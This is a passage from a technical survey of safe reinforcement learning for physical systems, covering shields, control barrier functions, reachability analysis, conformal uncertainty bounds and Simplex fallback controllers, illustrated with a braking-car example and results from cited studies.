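Two assumptions limit how useful the proof is for a physical system. First, the designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for any that are, because no number of samples can show that an event that has never occurred is impossible. Second, the method samples every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so it needs a simulator.

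In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) try to do without that simulator. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The policy gathers data as it learns, and every 1,000 episodes the program updates its probability intervals and computes a new shield.

A cautious shield blocks actions known to be risky, but it also blocks actions about which there is little data, so the system never collects the data it lacks. In some tasks, the policy settled on the first permitted route and never found better ones. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let 5% of actions bypass the shield and be chosen at random. This improves learning but removes the safety guarantee during training.

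The length of the horizon also affected both safety and reward. In one task, the policy chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding one carries a risk of failure. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the shield let the policy take that road, and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, no runs were unsafe, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another task, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. Updating the shield more often did not reliably help, because the policy has to adapt each time.

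Some methods learn long-term risk directly, without building a model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a network to estimate whether a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection, will end safely. Their shield uses this estimate to make risky manoeuvres less likely instead of forbidding them, so it reduces risk but has no proven limit on the risk that remains. On a simulated city map, it cut violations during training by 87% compared with the same manoeuvres without a shield.

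### Control barrier functions

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to sort. A control barrier function replaces the list with a formula h(x) that is zero or positive in the states the filter treats as safe and negative elsewhere. At each step, the filter requires

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses (it is unrelated to the discount factor). If h is not negative now, it cannot be negative after the next step, or after any later one. The system therefore stays in the safe region as long as some action always satisfies the condition. A small γ lets the margin shrink only slowly, while γ = 1 lets the system use up the whole margin in a single step.

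For the car, a suitable choice is the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = gap − v²/(2a)

Suppose that the car travels a distance d during one step while braking at a rate b. The gap shrinks by d. Because the car also slows down, its stopping distance shrinks by d·b/a. The margin h therefore falls by d(1 − b/a), and the condition becomes

d(1 − b/a) ≤ γh.

Full braking (b = a) leaves the margin unchanged, and holding the speed reduces it by the full distance d. At 15 m/s on the dry road, with a = 8 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds, d is about 1.5 m. The table gives the gentlest braking that the filter accepts at that speed.

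| Gap | Margin h | Least braking, γ = 0.1 | Least braking, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 25.9 m | none | none |
| 28 m | 13.9 m | 0.55 m/s² | none |
| 20 m | 5.9 m | 4.8 m/s² | none |
| 15 m | 0.9 m | 7.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

With γ = 0.1, the filter starts slowing the car gently from about 29 m. With γ = 1, it lets the policy hold the car's speed until about 15.6 m and then requires nearly full braking within a step or two. Both settings prevent the collision, but the lower γ gives a more comfortable ride and makes the filter intervene more often.

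The filter changes the proposed action u_RL as little as it can. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_RL‖² subject to h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x).

When the gap is 28 m and γ is 0.1, the filter replaces a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² with braking at 0.55 m/s², but leaves proposed braking at 3 m/s² unchanged.

With several controls, such as steering and braking, a computer has to solve this problem many times a second. Kushwaha and Biron (2025) explain in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that this is practical because, in continuous time, the condition limits how fast h may fall, and for many machines the rate of change of h depends linearly on the controls. The filter then has to minimise a quadratic expression under linear constraints, a standard problem called a quadratic programme. The review cites a motion planner for target tracking in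 which an RL controller proposes each input and a quadratic programme corrects it.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. The gap alone does not work. With γ = 0.5 and the obstacle 2 m away, the condition requires a gap of at least 1 m after the next step. A car at 15 m/s covers 1.46 m in that step even under full braking, so no action satisfies the condition. The formula has to account for how long the car takes to stop, and nobody can simply write down such a formula for a walking robot or a chemical reactor.

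The filter also fails if it starts too late. On the wet road, with a = 4 m/s² and the car travelling at 15 m/s with a gap of 28 m, h is −0.1 m. The condition then requires h to increase, which would take more braking than the tyres can deliver. With the correct value of a and γ = 0.1, the filter would have begun braking at a gap of about 43 m, so the car would not have reached that state.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

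Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the margin instead of asking the designer to guess a formula. It extends the safety game to continuous states. Let ℓ(x) be the present distance to the unsafe set, u the control and w a disturbance such as wind. The value V(x) is the smallest distance that will ever occur if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(x_next) }

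A program starts with V = ℓ and applies this rule until the values stop changing. In continuous time, the rule becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, which gives the method its name. A safe continuation exists exactly where V is positive, so this region is the largest that any filter could allow. The learned policy can act freely inside it, and the filter has to take over only at the edge.

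For the car, ℓ is the gap and the best control is full braking. The smallest gap is the one left when the car has stopped, so V = gap − v²/(2a), the same formula as before. Few systems have such a simple solution, so engineers usually have to compute V numerically on a grid.

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points for each variable, the grid for the car's two variables has 10,000 cells. The grid for a drone described by three position coordinates and three velocities has 100⁶, or 10¹², cells, and at four bytes per cell, one copy of V takes up four terabytes. Adding the drone's orientation and rates of rotation brings the total to 12 variables and 10²⁴ cells.

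A coarser grid requires less computation but is less accurate. Twenty points per variable reduce the six-dimensional grid to 64 million cells, but points spread over 100 m are then about 5 m apart, farther than a car at 15 m/s travels in three control steps. A neural network can approximate V in higher dimensions, but the guarantee is lost unless someone also proves a bound on the network's error.

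### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids computing V for every state by planning ahead from the current one. At each step, it searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the learned policy's proposal. Every predicted state must be safe, and the last must lie in a set where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The system executes only the first action, and then the filter plans again. If the search fails, the system continues with the previous plan, which the filter has already shown to be safe.

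For the car, the final set could be "standing still in front of the obstacle". When the policy proposes holding the current speed, the filter looks for a plan that holds it for one step and then stops the car in time. At 28 m, such a plan exists on the dry road but not on the wet road, where the car depends on the plan it was already following.

This method can handle many more state variables than a grid, but it has to solve an optimisation problem within each time step. A longer plan takes more computation, and a plan that is too short makes the filter reject safe actions. From 15 m/s, the car needs 1.9 seconds (19 steps) to stop on the dry road and 3.75 seconds (38 steps) on the wet road. A filter that plans 20 steps ahead works on the dry road. On the wet road, it would reject a speed of 15 m/s even with the obstacle a kilometre away, because no 20-step plan ends with the car at rest.

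### What "verified" means

In all these methods, the proof holds only for the model of the machine. Suppose the car's filter uses the dry-road deceleration of 8 m/s² with γ = 1, but the road is wet and the policy's actions would keep the car at 15 m/s. At a gap of 28 m, the filter calculates a margin of 13.9 m and allows the action. It doesn't command hard braking until the gap is 14.5 m. The tyres can provide only 4 m/s² on the wet road, so the car hits the obstacle at 10.4 m/s. It would have hit at 1 m/s if it had started braking at 28 m.

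The proof doesn't cover perception either. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the camera misses an obstacle, the filter receives the wrong gap and approves actions that would be safe only on an empty road.

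## Measuring how far a prediction can be trusted

The safety proof for the filter that failed on the wet road was sound, but the filter used the wrong value for the car's deceleration. Engineers can't measure the right value in advance for every road, but they can estimate how far off it may be and have the filter use the worst plausible value. The car's safety then depends on that estimate.

### Noise and ignorance

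Suppose an engineer brakes the car 20 times on one wet road and the deceleration varies between 3.6 and 4.4 m/s² because of puddles and tyre temperature. More tests will estimate the average more precisely, but individual stops will vary as much as before. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the world. If the car has never braked on wet cobblestones, the uncertainty about its deceleration there is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data, and some tests would remove most of it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may find both answers equally likely in either case, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

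What counts as noise depends on what the system measures. If the car has no rain sensor, the difference between wet and dry stops looks like noise, but adding a sensor makes much of that difference predictable.

A safety check must account for both kinds of uncertainty. After 10,000 tests on one road, the average deceleration there is known almost exactly, so a check that counted only epistemic uncertainty would use the average, even though about half of all stops are weaker than that. If the check counted only noise, it would apply the wet road's ±0.4 m/s² to the cobblestones, where nobody has measured deceleration. On an unfamiliar surface, the car can slow down and collect data, but noise requires a permanent margin.

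Hüllermeier and Waegeman split epistemic uncertainty further, into uncertainty from having too little data to find the best model of the chosen kind and uncertainty about whether that kind of model is right. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares usage in physics and computer science, notes that machine-learning researchers usually take epistemic uncertainty to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters, which leaves out the possibility that the kind of model is wrong.

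### Calibration and coverage

The coverage of an interval is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside it. If an estimate is calibrated, its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. If they contain it only 80% of the time, the filter accepts actions that are too dangerous, and if they contain it 99.9% of the time, the car brakes when it doesn't need to.

Calibration alone doesn't make an estimate useful. A single interval from 3.5 to 9 m/s² for every road might have exactly 95% coverage, but because only the lower end matters for braking, the car would treat a dry road as a wet one. A better estimator gives a narrow interval on the dry road and a lower one on the wet road, with the same coverage overall.

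### Gaussian processes

For any input, a Gaussian process outputs a mean μ, which is its prediction, and a standard deviation σ. The designer first chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two inputs should resemble each other. If the input is the depth of water on the road, a common kernel sets the correlation between the decelerations at depths x and x′ to

ρ = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

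where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the resemblance fades. After one precise test at depth x′, the standard deviation at depth x is

σ(x) = σ₀√(1 − ρ²),

where σ₀ is the standard deviation before any test. Take σ₀ = 2 m/s², ℓ = 1 mm and a single test on a dry road. At a depth of 0.1 mm, σ is only 0.2 m/s². At 2 mm it is 1.98 m/s², almost as large as before the test. The uncertainty therefore grows by itself wherever data are missing, which makes the method attractive for safety. Measurement noise enters as a separate variance.

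But these figures depend on ℓ. With ℓ = 3 mm, σ at a depth of 2 mm drops from 1.98 to 1.20 m/s², even though nobody has run another test. Engineers usually choose the length scale that makes the observed data most probable, but *Multi-fidelity Gaussian process surrogate modeling for regression problems in physics* (2024) warns that the resulting variance tends to be too small. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) also finds that calibration depends strongly on how the user chooses such settings.

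A Gaussian process's band of two standard deviations can miss part of the true function even when the kernel is exactly right. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this on 100 random functions built from the same kernel that the Gaussian process used, with 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. The true function left the band μ ± 2σ somewhere in about 27% of the data sets, though the rate varied greatly between functions. The test is demanding, because the band is meant to contain the value at any one input about 95% of the time, not the whole function, and the measurements came from only a quarter of the input range. It is still relevant to control, because a controller that may pick any input needs a band that holds everywhere.

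The same work then tested SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine's settings by trying only those it predicts to be safe. On one test function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting with the two-standard-deviation band, and none did with a mathematically valid band.

That valid band required the function's norm, which measures how strongly the function varies relative to the kernel. The experimenters knew the norm only because they had built the function themselves. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, explain that engineers currently cannot derive a limit on this norm from what they know about a machine, and propose using a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error instead. If the deceleration can change by at most 1 m/s² per millimetre of water and the measurement error is at most 0.2 m/s², a reading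 of 6 m/s² at 1 mm proves a deceleration of at least 4.8 m/s² at 2 mm. An engineer can at least argue about those two limits on physical grounds.

Other researchers try to correct the variance itself, usually by inflating it everywhere. In *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023) criticise this approach because it may make the intervals too wide. They instead choose separate kernel settings for the intervals so that these match the observed errors. In *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026) fit the model from the start to optimise the quality of its predicted distribution, and report better calibration than standard Gaussian processes when the model is misspecified.

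### Ensembles of networks

An ensemble is a set of neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. If each network outputs a mean and a variance, the average of the variances estimates the noise, and the spread of the means indicates the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict decelerations of 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 m/s², each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². The average variance is 0.09 and the variance of the means is 0.02, so the total variance is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.33 m/s².

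Ensembles handle camera images and other inputs that are hard to write a kernel for, but training does not force the spread of their predictions to equal the error. Five networks trained only on dry roads may all wrongly predict 8 m/s² on ice. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that networks usually learn the noise estimate by assuming bell-shaped errors, and that if the errors have another shape, even unlimited data will not make the estimate reliable. They treat the spread of an ensemble as a heuristic that still needs checking against measured errors.

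### Conformal prediction on the car

Conformal prediction does this checking. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, stresses that the method makes no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, keeps some data out of the training and uses them only for calibration. In its simplest form, the car needs no model at all:

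1. Brake the car 99 times, in conditions that represent those it will meet, and record each deceleration.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, here 0.05.
3. Sort the results and find the one at position α(n + 1), counting from the smallest. With n = 99, that is the fifth-smallest.
4. Use this value as the lower bound.

A new test meets the bound with probability at least 95%. If nothing distinguishes the new test from the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 positions in the combined sorted list. It falls below the fifth-smallest old result only if it lands in one of the lowest five positions, which has a 5 in 100 chance. This reasoning doesn't require a model of the tyres or the water, or an assumption that the results follow a bell curve.

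If the fifth-smallest deceleration is 5 m/s², the car needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. If the gap is 28 m, the filter calculates that 5.5 m will remain once the car has stopped.

A single bound for all roads is crude, but a predictive model can refine it. Angelopoulos and Bates divide each calibration error by the model's own uncertainty estimate u, which may come from a Gaussian process or an ensemble. A lower bound only needs to guard against overestimates, so the score is (predicted − actual)/u. If the 95th-smallest of the 99 scores is 2.5, the bound for a new case is the prediction minus 2.5u. On a dry road with a predicted deceleration of 8 m/s² and u = 0.2, the bound is 7.5 m/s² and the stopping distance is 15.0 m. On a wet road with a prediction of 4.5 m/s² and u = 0.4, they are 3.5 m/s² and 32.1 m. The coverage guarantee holds even if u is unrelated to the actual error,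 but the bounds are then too cautious on easy roads and not cautious enough on difficult ones.

### What the 95% does not cover

The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Tests from July and a drive in January are not exchangeable, and neither are successive moments of one drive, because each state depends on the one before.

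Even when cases are exchangeable, the 95% is only an average over all of them, and so has the same weakness as the cost budget. If 96% of stops happen on roads where the car decelerates at 5 m/s² or more, and 4% on wet roads where it manages only 4 m/s², the bound of 5 m/s² fails in every wet-road stop but still has 96% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee a given coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate wet and dry roads separately, but they must identify the groups beforehand and run separate tests for each.

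The guarantee also averages over all the sets of 99 calibration tests that the engineer might have run, but the car uses the bound from only one set, so its true coverage depends partly on luck. For n tests, the true coverage follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 tests and α = 0.05, there is about one chance in 20 that the true coverage is below 91%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest around 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

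Bounding rare failures takes far more tests. The position α(n + 1) must be at least 1, or the sorted list contains no suitable value and the only valid bound is infinite. For α = 0.05, the minimum is 19 tests. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it is 99,999, and the bound is then the worst result among them. Even at that rate, a controller that makes ten decisions a second could miss a bound about once every 2.8 hours of driving. With a modest number of tests, conformal prediction can therefore correct a model's errors at the 90% or 95% level, but it can't establish very low failure rates.

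### Adjusting the margin after each error

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the working error rate αₜ change over time. At each step, the method forms an interval from past errors using αₜ, observes the true value, and then updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it did not, and η is a step size. With a target of α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out 19 hits, which is exactly the 5% target. The rule resembles the Lagrangian method's update of its multiplier.

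For any sequence of data at all, Gibbs and Candès prove that the observed error rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(Tη).

If αₜ starts at 0.05, this bound is 0.96/(0.01T). After 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving, the error rate may be as high as 14.6%. After 10,000 steps, it is at most about 6%. A larger η tightens the bound and helps the intervals adapt faster, but it also makes them fluctuate between too wide and too narrow.

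Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility. For four stocks on which fixed intervals had clearly failed, the adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. They measured coverage over two-year windows, which is reasonable for an investor with many small bets but less so for a car, which could crash the first time an outcome falls outside its interval.

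The method does not guarantee that the next interval will contain the true value. If the road turns wet without warning, the first interval is wrong, and the method corrects it only after the car has braked less effectively than predicted. The method can also meet its target miss rate without giving useful intervals. Six misses in a row push αₜ below zero and make the next interval infinite, and an infinite interval always counts as a hit. A method that gave infinite intervals at 95% of steps and worthless ones at the rest would meet the same long-run target. For this reason, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the long-run guarantee weaker than the standard one. The guarantee also depends on observing the true value after each prediction, and driving without braking provides little data about the brakes.

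### Five learned filters with conformal corrections

These methods suit safety filters that use a neural network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value V, because the network's errors have no proven bound. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses conformal prediction to measure how much such a network overestimates safety.

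Tabbara and colleagues simulated a car that must overtake a slower vehicle while another approaches in the opposite direction. A hand-designed controller drives the car forward without avoiding either vehicle. They trained five value networks, each with its own avoidance policy, which differed only in their random starting weights. For calibration, they took one state from each of 10,000 simulated runs, because states from the same run are not exchangeable. From each state, they ran the avoidance policy to find the safety margin it achieved. The conformal method turned overestimates of this margin into a correction, which the filter subtracts from V. When the corrected value for the next state is zero or less, the avoidance policy takes over.

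The results below are for α = 0.06, with 50 runs each. A violation is a collision or a departure from the road.

| Controller | Correction to V | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 46% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five, choosing a network at every step | – | 4% |
| All five, keeping one network until the danger passes | – | 6% |

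Every filter helped, but the corrections show that a single network's output deserves little trust, because five identical training procedures gave errors that differed by a factor of almost three. The ensemble came close to the best network without beating it, even with the poor second network included, and nobody knows before testing which network is best. The ensemble intervenes only if all five corrected values are zero or less, and then follows the network with the highest value. It doesn't use the spread between networks to measure uncertainty. With 50 runs, the difference between 2% and 4% is a single run.

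A smaller α means a larger correction and an earlier switch, so violations should fall as α falls, but they didn't fall steadily. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the small number of runs and, more importantly, to a change in the states the car visits that the correction causes. They collected the calibration states from a car that switched when V reached zero. The corrected filter switches earlier, so the calibration errors may no longer be representative. The change also affected the avoidance policies, which had learned to escape from states close to danger. A large correction made them take over far from any vehicle, where they had little training.

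On this reading, network 2 crashed most often partly because its filter was the most cautious. We can't tell from the experiment whether this is true, because a large correction is also a sign of a poor network. But the underlying problem isn't specific to network 2. Calibration measures errors in the states that one controller visits, and the engineer then uses the result to change that controller. Calibrating again with the new threshold would produce another threshold and another set of states.

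Tabbara and colleagues avoid this circularity by freezing the finished system and testing whole runs. They draw N new starting states, count the k runs that end in a violation, and derive a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution for the probability that a run is safe. For 50 runs with two violations, the mean is 94% and the 5th percentile is 88%. Because each complete run counts as one case, this certificate covers switching and its side effects. It no longer holds if the threshold changes, and it applies only to starting states like those in the test.

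*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tested a conformal shield far outside its calibration conditions. An RL policy controlled the throttle of a simulated F-16 and had to hold a set airspeed at the end of each run. The shield, calibrated in undisturbed flight, added an error margin to a simple prediction of the next airspeed. Under the harshest disturbances, 19 of 20 runs met the requirement with the conformal shield, 15 with a plain limit on throttle changes, and 12 with neither. In normal flight, the margin slowed the response, and the airspeed took 6.3 seconds to settle after a change of target instead of 2.3. The conformal proof does not extend to the disturbances tested, although Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee. Even for undisturbed flight, they had set the margin to allow misses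 in 30% of cases. The experiment does support the weaker claim that a rough margin can help where its stated probability no longer holds.

### A switching threshold that adapts

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that adjusts its margin while the system runs, because recalibration cannot keep up with a system that changes its own states. The filter uses camera images to predict the safety value of an action, recalculates that value when the next image arrives, and treats any drop as an error. After repeated errors, it requires a higher value before accepting an action.

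Huriot and colleagues compared this with a fixed threshold in two simulations. In the first, a car with adjustable steering drove past two obstacles to a goal, in 16 runs per condition. They set the target error rate to 20% and, in some conditions, randomly disturbed the speed and steering. In the second, CarGoal from Safety-Gymnasium, an RL policy drove to a series of goals among hazards in 25 runs of 1,000 steps, with a target error rate of 10%. The table gives averages per run. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is below its limit.

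| | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Interventions, fixed | Interventions, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering task, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Steering task, speed and steering disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
| CarGoal | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 | 435.0 | 463.4 |

In CarGoal, the adaptive filter led to one-seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed filter, with only a slightly higher intervention rate (46.3% compared with 43.5%). But both filters greatly reduced the number of goals reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed filter and 0.8 with the adaptive one.

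These unsafe steps are not collisions. A network produces both the safety value and most of the "observed" value used as the truth one step later. The method therefore detects predictions that disagree with the next prediction. If the network makes the same mistake in successive images, the two values agree and the threshold does not change, perhaps until an obstacle is very close.

Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. In the long run, the original policy may choose the action while the safety value is below the limit in at most a share α of steps. In the steering task, that permits one step in five, but the filter stayed below 0.5%. Since the theorem would also hold for far worse results, the evidence for the method comes from the simulations rather than the proof.

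In both filter studies, the controller that takes over is a learned policy that is not assumed to be safe. A wider margin triggers the handover sooner, but this does not help if that controller then steers into the oncoming vehicle.

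## Fallback controllers and the rule for switching to them

Switching to a fallback controller protects the car only if that controller can keep it safe from then on. Engineers therefore choose a fallback controller simple enough to analyse, work out the states from which it can keep the system safe, and let the learned policy act only while the system remains in those states.

### The Simplex architecture

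This arrangement, called Simplex, predates deep learning and was originally meant to make software upgrades safe. Stopping a plant is expensive and a faulty upgrade can be worse, so many operators kept outdated systems. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe Simplex as a way to introduce new control software while a machine is running, and demonstrate it on a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, a co-author, returned to the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

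Simplex has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a trusted fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses at every time step which one controls the machine. A learned policy may perform better than the fallback, but nobody can prove that it is safe, so the machine always needs the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes Simplex as the run-time layer for machines that use large language and vision models.

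### Verifying the fallback

A common way to verify a fallback controller has four steps:

1. Choose an equilibrium, a safe state in which the system can remain, such as a pendulum standing upright.
2. Approximate the equations of motion near that state by linear ones, and design a linear controller for them. A linear-quadratic regulator, for example, minimises a weighted total of squared error and squared control effort over time.
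3. Find a function V(x) that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and always falling while the fallback is in charge. For a linear controller, engineers usually try V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix of weights.
4. Find the largest c for which the states with V(x) ≤ c all lie in the safe set, V still falls under the original equations, and the fallback's commands stay within the motors' limits.

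The states with V(x) ≤ c form an invariant set, because the system would have to increase V to leave it.

A system with one variable shows how cautious the result can be. Suppose a tilt x changes at the rate dx/dt = x + u, and the motor can supply any u between −1 and 1. Without control, the tilt grows exponentially. A linear-quadratic regulator that weights squared tilt three times as heavily as squared effort gives u = −3x, so dx/dt = −2x and the tilt dies away. The function V = x² falls at a rate of 4x². But the motor can supply −3x only while the tilt is between −1/3 and 1/3, so the linear analysis verifies only that range.

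The fallback also works outside the verified range. At a tilt of 0.5, the motor pushes at its limit and dx/dt is −0.5, so the tilt still shrinks. The fallback recovers from any tilt below 1. A decision module that lets the policy act only inside the verified range therefore keeps it from acting in two-thirds of the states where it could safely act.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this approach to a real pendulum balanced upright on the end of a rotating arm. Two angles and two speeds describe its state. They chose the controller's gains by pole placement, which sets how quickly errors die away, and approximated the recoverable states by an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1. To test the ellipsoid, they simulated the fallback from points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback never failed in these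 simulations, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

### Simulating one step and then the fallback

Model predictive shielding recovers much of the wasted range by testing recoverability directly. Before each learned action, the decision module

1. simulates that action for one time step,
2. simulates the fallback from the resulting state until the system enters the invariant set, and
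3. allows the action only if every simulated state is safe. Otherwise, the fallback acts now.

For the car, the fallback is full braking and the invariant set is standstill. At 15 m/s on the dry road, the car needs 14.1 m to stop. With the obstacle 16.0 m away, holding the speed for one step leaves 14.5 m, so the module allows it. At 14.5 m, holding the speed for another step would leave 13.0 m, so the module rejects it and the car brakes, stopping with 0.4 m to spare.

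Braking at 14.5 m is safe because the module simulated braking from that state when it approved the previous action. By the same reasoning, every approved action leaves the car in a recoverable state if the car starts in one and the model is correct. The car at the 28 m mark on the wet road is not in a recoverable state, so no switching rule can keep it safe.

The predictive safety filter in the section on run-time checks searches for a suitable plan. Model predictive shielding tests only one plan, which takes less computation but may reject an action that another plan would have made safe. One simulation is enough only if the model is exact. If wind or friction may vary, the module has to track the whole set of states that the system might reach. Standard methods enclose that set in simple, slightly larger shapes. The excess accumulates with each step, so the module may reject safe actions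 when it predicts many steps ahead.

Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, drop the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. Their system relies on run-time checks instead, so engineers can use powerful fallback controllers that are hard to analyse. But each check must finish within the control period. If one doesn't, such a system must follow a sequence of commands that an earlier check approved.

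### Switching too late

Suppose the car's check takes a whole time step to compute. At a gap of 14.5 m it should reject the policy's action, but the result arrives 0.1 seconds later, when the gap is 13.0 m. The car then hits the obstacle at 4.1 m/s despite full braking. To prevent this, the module has to predict the state two steps ahead instead of one, because that is when the fallback will take effect.

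Delays of this size do occur. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues found that a complete cycle including the neural network took up to 3.98 ms of the 4 ms control period. Their decision module also checks that the network's commands arrive on time, so the fallback can replace a late one.

A physical machine can also respond more slowly than its model. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering commands at random moments and recorded whether the fallback kept the robot within the limit. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs, but the real robot needed a much longer prediction.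 The table combines their results for three fallback arrangements and three path curvatures.

| Prediction | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and never more than 4.13 ms, so computation was not the cause. The equations leave out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, which is the more likely cause. Predicting further ahead makes up for these omissions, but the engineers chose how far by trial and error, so the proof does not cover that choice. Even with no violations in 70 interventions, the true violation rate could be as high as about 4%.

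### Rapid alternation

If control switches to the fallback and back to the policy at the same boundary, the fallback brings the system just inside it, the policy drives it out again, and the cycle repeats. This wears out motors and, if the switching is fast, can make the system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own.

One remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. On the pendulum, the fallback takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control only when xᵀPx falls below 0.1. Because xᵀPx grows with the square of the distance from equilibrium, the pendulum must first come back to within about a third of the distance from equilibrium to the boundary.

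Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time in fallback mode. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) set an earlier robot's dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in their simulations. The robot must stay in fallback mode for that long even if it returns to the path in the first second, and at the fallback's top speed of 0.5 m/s it covers about 6 m. The 2026 robot has no dwell time, and its fallback returns control to the policy when the robot enters a small verified ellipsoid around the path. Tightening that condition by up to 20% made no systematic difference, probably because the ellipsoid is already well inside the region where the policy may act.

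### A small verified region makes the system timid

The 2025 robot also shows how much a cautious fallback can reduce performance. Its learned policy came from offline RL, which trains on recorded data. The fallback steered towards a point 1 m ahead on the path. Jäger and colleagues ran about 1.19 million simulations to find the states from which the fallback recovers. Even when the robot started only 0.5 m from the path, it could oscillate without settling in time, which limited the region where the policy was allowed to act.

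On a simulated track with sharp corners, the learned policy averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed up to 1.38 m from the path, beyond the 1 m limit. The combined Simplex system stayed within 0.71 m but lost the policy's speed advantage, averaging 0.492 m/s, almost the same as the fallback alone at 0.490 m/s. On a gently curving track, the combined system matched the policy's speed, which suggests that the fallback rarely had to act.

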